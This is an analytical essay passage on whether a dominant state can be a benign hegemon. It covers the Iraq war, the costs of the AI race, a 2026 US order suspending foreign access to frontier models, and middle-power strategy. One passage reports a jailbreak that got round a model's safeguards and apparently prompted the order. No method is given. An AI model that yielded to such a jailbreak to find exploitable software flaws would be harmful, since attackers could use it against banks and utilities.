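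Monteiro argues that a dominant state can end up in these wars even if it only wants to keep things as they are. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other. With only one great power, it has no such protector, so it may build up its own weapons. It may also try a small change to the status quo because it isn't sure how the dominant state will react. Either can lead to war. The 1991 war to free Kuwait was a defence of the status quo, and most governments supported it, so frequent wars are not in themselves evidence of overreach. Monteiro classes the toppling of the Afghan and Iraqi governments differently, as attempts by the dominant state to change the status quo in its own favour.

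Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, disputes Monteiro's account of how small conflicts draw in larger powers and finds unipolarity more peaceful than theorists predict. A more serious objection is that the frequency of wars matters less than their size. The First World War killed about 10 million soldiers, and the Second killed more than 50 million people. Suppose American dominance reduces the annual chance of a war that kills 50 million from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent. That would prevent an average of 150,000 deaths a year, or 3.3 million over 22 years, which is more than any serious estimate of the deaths in the four wars.

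Monteiro agrees that the absence of great-power war is an important contribution to peace. But war between great powers is impossible by definition when there is only one, so he thinks the question of such wars belongs in the debate about how long unipolarity will last. He adds that recent wars may be less deadly for reasons unrelated to the number of great powers, such as the American preference for expensive weapons that keep casualties down. Nuclear weapons are another possible reason, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly either. Nobody knows how much of the reduction in the example, if any, is due to American dominance. Monteiro concludes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that American preponderance has significant benefits but will also keep leading to wars.

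### Judgement when nobody can say no

J. William Fulbright, an American senator who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in *The Arrogance of Power* (1966) that "power tends to confuse itself with virtue". The book was mainly a criticism of the Vietnam War. He argued that a great nation comes to believe its strength proves its goodness and obliges it to remake other countries in its own image, and that it also overestimates what strength can achieve. He thought the remedy was open dissent at home, which he considered a service to the country.

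Fulbright knew from experience how easily dissent fails. In August 1964 he guided the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution through the Senate, where it passed by 88 votes to 2. The resolution let President Johnson use force in Vietnam as he saw fit. It followed two reported attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Fulbright came to regret his role.

The Vietnam War is an awkward example for the claim that dominance without rivals causes overreach, because the United States had powerful rivals at the time. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and fear of Chinese intervention helped keep American ground troops from invading it. The rivals limited the war but didn't prevent it. Countries that were never dominant have also badly misjudged their wars, as Japan did in 1941. So states can judge badly even when they have rivals, though a lack of rivals may remove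 one limit on the damage.

Psychologists have tested whether power itself makes judgement worse. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, paid volunteers to play games in which a leader decided how to divide money with followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers or more discretion. In the second, with 240, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. This finding is the most relevant to benevolent hegemony, because it concerns people who started out behaving well.

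Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Power and overconfident decision-making*, ran five experiments on another failing, overconfidence. In three of them, volunteers recalled a time when they had power over somebody and then made decisions with money at stake. In another, the researchers measured people's power at work, and in the remaining one they assigned people to powerful or subordinate roles. People who felt powerful were more overconfident and lost money because of it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent, which suggests that criticism can reduce overconfidence.

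Experiments that ask people to recall a time they had power have replicated poorly. One found that the exercise made people worse at taking another person's perspective, but the effect almost vanished when the Many Labs 3 project (2016) repeated the study with more than 3,000 people. This doesn't refute the experiments that gave people real control over money or assigned them roles, but those still need large independent replications.

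Even if all these results hold up, it is hard to generalize from laboratory volunteers to governments. Governments have legislatures, courts and intelligence agencies, which may correct a leader's mistakes or go along with them. The experiments also changed the power of individuals, whereas unipolarity changes the power of countries. An American president had the same constitutional powers in 1995 as in 1985, although the Soviet Union had collapsed in between. Officials may feel more powerful when their country is, but nobody has shown this experimentally. The studies apply more directly to rulers who face little resistance at home, whether or not their countries are dominant.

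### Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew its dictator, Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush said the aims were to disarm Iraq of weapons of mass destruction, end Saddam's support for terrorism and free the Iraqi people. This war is the hardest case for anyone who relies on a hegemon's good intentions. Saddam's government had killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988 alone, some with poison gas, and many supporters of the war sincerely wanted to end such crimes.

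The years before the Iraq war are evidence against the simplest version of Waltz's argument. The United States had no equal for a decade, yet it left Saddam in power. *Benevolent Global Hegemony*, an essay in the journal Logos, recounts that Bush campaigned in 2000 on being humble abroad and then kept Clinton's defence budgets. By July 2001 Kristol and Kagan were so disappointed that they urged Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz to resign in protest. The United States could invade because it had no rival, but an invasion became likely only because of the attacks of September 2001.

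By then, according to the essay in Logos, 11 of the 18 people who had signed a 1998 letter calling for Saddam's removal had taken posts in the administration. The day after the attacks, Bush pressed his counterterrorism staff to find a link to Saddam. Wolfowitz argued that Iraq was a brittle dictatorship that might break within weeks. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, objected that attacking Iraq without evidence that it was involved would alienate America's allies. Bush sided with Powell for the moment, but told the adviser Richard Perle that he would turn to Iraq after Afghanistan.

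Many people warned against the war or its likely consequences. In September 2002, 33 scholars of international relations, including Waltz and Jervis, argued in a paid newspaper advertisement that war with Iraq was not in America's interest. In January 2003 American intelligence analysts told officials that Iraq was deeply divided and that its groups might well fight each other unless an occupying force stopped them. In February the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Wolfowitz called such estimates "wildly off the mark". The invasion force, including allies, had well under 200,000 troops on the ground.

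Several institutions might have stopped the war:

- **Congress** authorised it in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Reportedly, only a handful of senators had read the full intelligence assessment, which included the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme.
- **The intelligence agencies** mostly told the government what it already believed. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.
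- **The United Nations** had inspectors in Iraq from November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of its nuclear agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States gave up seeking a Security Council resolution to authorise the war and invaded anyway.
- **Allies** could only refuse to take part. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, but this only changed the route of the invasion.

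A rival superpower might have done more to deter the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972, and an American invasion during the Cold War would have risked a confrontation with the Soviets. In 2003 Russia objected but could do little else.

Estimates of deaths from the Iraq War vary widely because researchers counted different things. Iraq Body Count, a British project, counts civilian deaths documented in press reports and official records, so it misses unrecorded deaths. The other estimates come from household interviews. The Iraq Family Health Survey, by Iraq's government and the World Health Organization, estimated violent deaths. Burnham and colleagues (2006) in *The Lancet* and Hagopian and colleagues (2013) in *PLOS Medicine* estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected at pre-war rates.

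| Source | Period | What it counts | Estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003–2011 | Documented violent civilian deaths | about 115,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | March 2003–June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | March 2003–July 2006 | Excess deaths | 655,000 (393,000–943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003–June 2011 | Excess deaths | 405,000 (48,000–751,000) |

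The highest estimate, by Burnham and colleagues, is also the most disputed. They interviewed about 1,850 households, compared with more than 9,000 in the Iraq Family Health Survey, and critics have challenged how they chose the households. But even the lowest figures are in the hundreds of thousands if we allow for unrecorded deaths. Iraqis killed most of the victims, in an insurgency and civil war that the invasion made possible. Nearly 4,500 of the dead were American soldiers, so American voters bore only a small part of the loss.

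Before the Iraq War, the White House budget director suggested that it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023 Brown University's Costs of War project put the total at $2.9 trillion, including interest, the later war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and care for veterans until 2050.

### Was it an error of execution?

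Many of the war's supporters accept that it went badly but blame the way the United States fought it. In May 2003 the American occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army and banned senior members of Saddam's party from government jobs, which left hundreds of thousands of men, many of them armed, without work. The United States also had too few troops to keep order. In 2007 Bush sent about 30,000 more and changed tactics, and Iraq Body Count's civilian death toll fell from about 26,000 that year to about 10,000 in 2008. These supporters conclude that a better plan would have worked from the start. Some also blame the rise of Islamic State on the Obama administration's withdrawal of the last troops in 2011.

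The improvement in 2008 is evidence that the methods mattered, although Sunni tribes had begun turning against al-Qaeda before the extra troops arrived, and militias had already driven many people out of mixed neighbourhoods. But the defence doesn't account for the missing weapons, which were the main public reason for the war, because a better plan for the occupation would not have changed whether they existed.

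The bad planning is also hard to separate from the decision to invade. Officials believed the war would be quick and cheap, which is the kind of overconfidence Fulbright described. That belief made the war attractive and also led them to send too few troops. If Bush had told Congress that the war would take several hundred thousand soldiers and $800 billion, fewer members might have voted for it.

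A defender of hegemony can still argue that one disastrous war in twenty years is acceptable because hegemony prevents larger ones. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to give up the idea that good intentions make a dominant state safe.

### Upkeep and the AI empires

The $815 billion for Iraq did not ruin the United States, as it was about half a percent of American output over the years it covers. The argument that dominance exhausts a state is about costs that continue year after year. Waltz thought dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. He cited Ted Robert Gurr, who studied 336 political systems and blamed imperial decay mainly on the misuse of concentrated power.

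The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of Oxford University and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, applied the exhaustion argument to AI in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Their essay, which appeared in Russian as *Гегемония в кредит* ("Hegemony on Credit"), calls the United States and China a new kind of empire because other countries depend on them for advanced AI. They think that empires fall more often from exhaustion than from attack, and that the contest may depend less on who builds human-level AI first than on who can pay for the race.

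The argument's main examples come from Britain. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was introducing old-age pensions. After 1945 the debts of two world wars forced it to sell imperial assets while it was building a welfare state. The general claim, as the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) summarises it, is that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but can hardly keep all three.

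Suppose a government raises 20 percent of national output in taxes and spends 2 percent on technology, 4 percent on its commitments abroad and 16 percent on welfare. It borrows the missing 2 percent each year at 4 percent interest. If it also borrows to pay the interest, and output doesn't grow, the interest bill will be about 1 percent of output after ten years and 2.4 percent after twenty. Governments can therefore put off choosing between these kinds of spending for a long time, especially if foreigners want to lend to them, as they do to the United States. They can also raise taxes. Britain did so in its 1909 budget to pay for both pensions and battleships, and it still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914.

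Some of the costs are already large. In 2024, the United States paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt and about $874 billion for defence, according to the essay's figures as reported by Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site. On the current path, interest will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion to capital spending in 2026. China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, funded mostly by long-term government bonds.

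Dominance explains only part of these figures. The essay attributes America's deficit to the rising cost of pensions and health care for the old, which the country would owe even if it closed every base abroad. Most of the spending on data centres is private, so shareholders and lenders will bear the first losses if it fails, although a crash could still leave the government with less revenue and more bailouts to fund. In China the state carries more of the risk directly.

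Britain's history is also a poor guide to dominance without rivals, because the naval race and the two world wars were expensive precisely because Britain had strong rivals. A state with none can cut its armed forces, as the United States did in the 1990s, when defence spending fell from over 5 percent of output to about 3 percent. The exhaustion argument therefore applies more strongly to a close race between the United States and China than to a world that either of them clearly dominates. Americans have a reason to doubt that they can afford to win such a race, but if they do win, other countries can expect exhaustion to do little to limit American power.

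While the AI race continues, its cost may be the main thing slowing it down. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Ferguson says that neither is meaningfully regulated and that the only constraints on them are financial and physical.

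## Whether AI leadership supplies a public good or an access that can be withheld

Advocates of American leadership in AI promise other countries safety, new medicines and the use of powerful models, and they tend to treat these as the same sort of benefit. But if the United States prevented an AI disaster that would have killed people everywhere, Brazilians would be safer even if their government were on bad terms with the American one. Access to a frontier model is different, because the model's American owner can sell it to Brazilians, ration it or cut it off. The economic theory of hegemony explains why a dominant state might pay to prevent the disaster, since it can't protect itself without protecting everyone else, but the theory gives no reason to expect that state to share its models.

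### Sorting the promised benefits

| Benefit | Can the supplier exclude a country? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a worldwide AI accident | No | Public |
| Safety methods and standards | Only by keeping them secret | Public once published |
| Defence against misuse | Partly | Public for software fixes anyone can install, club for early use of the model that finds the flaws |
| Medical discoveries | Partly | Public for published knowledge, private for the drugs |
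| Use of a frontier model | Yes | Club, as long as there is enough computing power |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Private, since a chip in Texas can't also be in Nairobi |

Knowledge of a medical treatment can spread long before many patients can get it. From 1996 doctors everywhere knew that combinations of drugs could control HIV, but a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 and very few Africans got it. In 2001 an Indian company offered a copy for $350 a year. If an AI system discovers a cancer drug, everyone may soon know how it works, but many patients will have to wait until somebody sells it cheaply.

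Defence against misuse is also partly a public good and partly a service that can be withheld. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker issues a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a model can also search one hospital's systems or one country's power grid for flaws, and only those with access get that service.

Preventing a global accident is a true public good, but one state may not be able to supply it alone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a rich resident with a high wall is still flooded if a careless neighbour builds a low one. Similarly, if any of several developers could cause an AI catastrophe, the leading country can't prevent it just by being careful itself. It also has to help or force the others to be careful.

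This is a good argument for a dominant state, because somebody must be able to stop careless developers. But a group of states might be able to do this too. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, along with EU members, would open their combined markets only to companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. This could influence any company that wants those customers, though not a secret military project. Most of the companies building the most capable systems are in the United States, so much of the safety it could supply would come from restraining its own developers.

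### The cut-off of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. Finance officials at that season's International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings privately raised it as often as slow growth or debt, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*. Banks around the world use much of the same software, so such a model endangers them all, but only those with access can use it to find their own flaws before an attacker does. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a handful of American firms as having a two-month head start by late May.

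Around the start of June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

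The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control powers that the government normally uses for goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to an Indian engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the danger.

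As far as Anthropic could tell, officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

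In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

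The government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month too. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment essay by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), says in one place that the government barred a public release and in another that it "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access. It is therefore unclear how formal the pressure was. The government later dropped this restriction as well.

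### The security case and its limits

The government had serious reasons to act. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly, anyone with an account might have had a tool for breaking into banks and water systems. Officials couldn't know right away how bad the jailbreak was, and a short suspension does little harm compared with a wave of attacks. They may also have had information they couldn't put in a letter. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for a similar reason. The company agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

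Keeping such a tool from criminals protects foreigners as well as Americans, so a justified suspension would be a public good. But the order separated users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Danish hospital lost access. When the government decided that some users could safely have Mythos back, it started with American ones. It may have found them easier to vet, but we would also expect this from a government that puts its own people first.

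American companies had withheld technology from foreigners before the June order. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea. During the war with Iran in 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the region at the White House's request. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) uses both cases to show that a country can lose a military capability through a decision it has no say in. The June order affected civilian users in a similar way.

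Allied governments' actions are hard to interpret. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes rapidly growing distrust of the United States. Yet in late June, before access to the models was fully restored, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that France had at first opposed joining. The EU may have judged that the agreement was useful despite the cut-off, or that it had no good alternative.

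### Conditions on American exports

American policy has alternated between rationing AI and promoting it. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the chips from adversaries such as China. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, and in July it launched a programme to export "full-stack" packages, in which American companies jointly sell a country chips, data centres, models and software. Such a package can save a poorer country a lot of trouble, but it makes changing suppliers expensive because the country would have to replace several things at once.

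In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates got a good deal from the United States on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. In return it promised to keep the chips from reaching other countries and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. Chatham House sees the UAE as having aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. A poorer country couldn't offer the same terms.

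The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* points out that the United States has used its technological dominance to seek trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain, a close ally.

A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 went further. As Brookings describes it, the draft told governments that signing Pax Silica was a commitment, and that they couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan joined as well as signing Pax Silica. But the draft didn't name China, and Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a joint effort by American allies. Reuters couldn't establish when or whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some officials were considering, not of settled policy.

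It is fair to charge for a club good, and these models cost a great deal to develop. A rule against passing chips on to a hostile army is also reasonable. Demanding that buyers avoid other suppliers is harder to defend, because it makes them less able to refuse the next demand. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, wants American programmes to help trusted partners build sovereign AI while reinforcing American technological leadership. These goals are compatible up to a point, but they conflict if sovereignty means being able to manage without the United States.

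### Four futures for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the best AI improves and how far the best systems outperform free or cheap ones, a gap they call the "frontier premium".

A supplier whose AI is only slightly better than the alternatives can't demand much, because its customers can easily switch. The faster AI improves, the more progress a country misses if it loses access for six months.

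In the scenario that Winter-Levy and his co-authors call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead. One company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has the means and a motive to restrict them. Its allies might still get access for government agencies, but the public would not get the most powerful systems. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the restrictions of June 2026 as the beginnings of such a regime. They advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

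The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The names seem to fit the remaining combinations in that order:

- **Slow progress and a large gap.** Access is still valuable, but a middle power has time to negotiate for it and to develop alternatives. A government might secure the best models for its hospitals and cyber defenders first.
- **Fast progress and a small gap.** Good models are available from many suppliers, so the difficulty is changing the economy and government quickly enough. In Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, middle powers have some advantage here because they don't have to spend their efforts on a race they were never going to win.
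- **Slow progress and a small gap.** A country gains most by using AI well. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model near the front of the pack is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping.

Using a slightly older AI model is a bigger problem in security than in manufacturing. A shipyard does fine with one, but a power company may not if its attackers have the newest model. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht therefore warns governments not to assume they will find the AI they need somewhere.

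### Leverage in the supply chain

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those worst for middle powers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies lead in the memory those chips need.

But the United States already has some control over these bottlenecks. ASML's most advanced machines contain American technology, and American rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping one of its most advanced machines to China. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold machines from the United States, the Americans could retaliate by withholding parts.

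Brookings accepts that the dependence is mutual but opposes using it to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make the dependence more visible so that both sides have a reason for restraint. This position differs less from the Carnegie essay's than it seems to, since a bottleneck can deter a cut-off only if the Americans think its owner might use it. Brookings is probably right that open threats would be foolish for countries that also rely on American troops.

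In a friendlier plan that Tom Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought, middle powers would help the United States beat China to superintelligence and make sure they were rewarded with continued access. They would have real bargaining power while the race was close. But if the United States won, it would need them less, so they would have to secure their reward before the race ended.

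### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share expensive things such as computing power and large training runs, while each controlled how it used AI at home. They would keep buying American products but make sure they could move their data and software to another supplier. Open models, which a country can download and keep, would serve as a fallback.

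Japan's Noetra project shows how partial this independence would be. It is developing models for robots and factories, an area where Japanese companies have valuable data, but plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips subject to American export rules. An order to stop selling such chips wouldn't disable those already in Japan, but it could prevent Noetra from expanding.

Money is another difficulty. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, who studies middle powers and AI, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on AI and other capital projects in 2026. The allies wouldn't have to match that spending to build a good model, but they would probably struggle to keep up with the best models.

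Their governments could do more as customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Spending 1 percent of this on European, Japanese and Korean AI would give those suppliers €20 billion a year, twice the total public money behind the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres. Brookings suggests that such contracts would help suppliers borrow and give them data from real use. The plan would require Europeans to buy from one another's companies, which they have often been reluctant to do.

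### Premises 3 and 4 for AI

Premise 3 is that the United States would use its lead to supply the promised goods. It has a strong motive to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, since Americans would die too. That motive is a weaker reason to share models, and people who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage have a reason to withhold them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that treats AI as a military resource will guard its best systems from third countries as well as from its rival. The strongest version of the argument for American leadership relies on this military advantage, so if it is right, generous sharing is less likely.

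The events of June 2026 are only one case, and the government restored access within three weeks. Still, institutions in fifteen countries gained access to Mythos and lost it in less than two weeks, and they had no part in either decision. Premise 3 is plausible for preventing disasters that would reach the United States, but whether it holds for access depends on what each administration wants.

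Premise 4, that the United States takes less than others gain, looks better at present. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that cheap open models limit what American companies can charge, so users keep most of the value. It compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that costs $1.15 per million units of output text, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. Claude sells for 22 times as much, so the limit is evidently not tight, but customers do have an alternative, and many people would pay far more than $25 for work that saves them hours.

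These good terms depend on competition, much of it Chinese. oiip's *The Great AI Game* attributes second-tier states' access to advanced AI mainly to open models that catch up within months, and says this may not last. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure, would make that access less reliable. Today's low prices are therefore poor evidence of what other countries would pay if the United States became dominant in AI.

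## Whether AI would remove the limits on a dominant state

Earlier hegemons faced limits besides their own good intentions. Other countries copied their technology and caught up, and some rivals acquired nuclear weapons. Hegemons also needed allies, foreign suppliers, and their own soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. These limits matter to premise 5 because they constrain even a government that no longer wants to restrain itself. The prospect of decline also gives a leading state a reason to accept Ikenberry's bargain.

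Much of the writing on whether AI would remove these limits is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence, and AGI would have to do specific tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, a country would gain little from an AI system's design for a better warship if it had no shipyard that could build it.

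### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Gilpin thought that dominant states decline partly because latecomers can copy their technology cheaply. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether AI could break this pattern. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow by 3 percent a year, it stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and growth may keep speeding up. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

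He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. A country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output, so larger economies grow faster in percentage as well as absolute terms. If k is 0.0003, a leader that starts with an output of 100 grows by 3 percent a year at first, and a follower that starts with 50 grows by 1.5 percent.

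| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

A few months later the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then. Davidson expects a real economy to reach the limits of technology eventually, after which other countries could catch up. He thinks the leader might prevent this by taking resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's energy could stay dominant after technology stopped improving. Taking resources on that scale is a long way off, but this is one of the few arguments that explain why dominance would last.

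Trade changes the result. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if all the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the American one. In Davidson's model, a country or trading bloc can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks AI might get the United States past that threshold, and he uses Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The American share is already 25 percent and can't grow eightfold, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of world output. By the same calculation, China's share would rise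 from 20 percent to about 67 percent.

But the Industrial Revolution is the closer parallel to AI, and much of Britain's eightfold gain came before it. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain already had about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and about 9 percent in 1870. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's slightly more than tripled. A similar rise would give the United States about 52 percent of world output, only just over the threshold. One precedent is weak evidence about AI, and the result changes a lot with the starting date.

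### What a leader needs from other countries

A bloc could pass the threshold more easily than the United States alone. On Davidson's figures, the European Union has about 15 percent of world output, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together with the United States, they have 50.5 percent, or 35.5 percent without the European Union. So if Davidson's model is right, America's allies can stop the United States from outgrowing the world by staying out of the bloc, as long as the American share stays well below half.

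They might have good reason to stop it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who isn't sure of being among the 26 should hesitate to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold an alliance together anyway. Denmark has less reason to count on that since the United States, a fellow democracy and ally, threatened Greenland, a Danish territory.

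Earlier powers also depended on foreigners for goods and money. In 1956 Britain, by then a former hegemon, invaded Egypt with France and Israel after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Investors began selling pounds, and the United States refused to support emergency loans unless Britain withdrew, which it soon did.

The United States could not quickly replace all its foreign suppliers today, especially ASML. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. At 3 percent growth a year, the United States would need 37 years to recover, so no sensible government would choose to end trade. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months, and if it doubled every week, 11 days. Recovery would probably take somewhat longer in each case, because in Davidson's equation a smaller economy also grows more slowly.

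The need for trade therefore weakens only once growth is faster than any country has experienced. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. The leader could also threaten separation to get trade terms that preserve its lead.

### Copying

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing, that other countries will copy the leader's technology. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of one they have access to, or take robots and chips apart to see how they work.

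He adds that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might earn the most by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they have. Germany would then have the robots and people who knew how to make them, and the robots could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might win those customers instead.

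Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending its export controls against authoritarian countries. In the other case he describes, a small group that wants to dominate the world seizes power in the United States.

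Governments would also try to steal AI technology they couldn't buy. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and China would presumably do the same if the United States got it first. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

### When a lead fades and when it grows

Followers that copy the leader may still not catch up, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026). The study models two economic blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but each can also widen the others. Better AI gets used more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

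Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is 10 points ahead in both the quality and the use of AI, and that copying closes a fifth of each gap every year, or 2 points at first. If each gap also adds a tenth of its size to the other, both fall to 9 after a year and continue to shrink. If each adds three tenths, both rise to 11 and continue to grow, even though the follower copies just as fast and neither gap would grow by itself. So a lead can become permanent even if AI systems never improve themselves, although Sytsma finds that self-improvement can also make it permanent.

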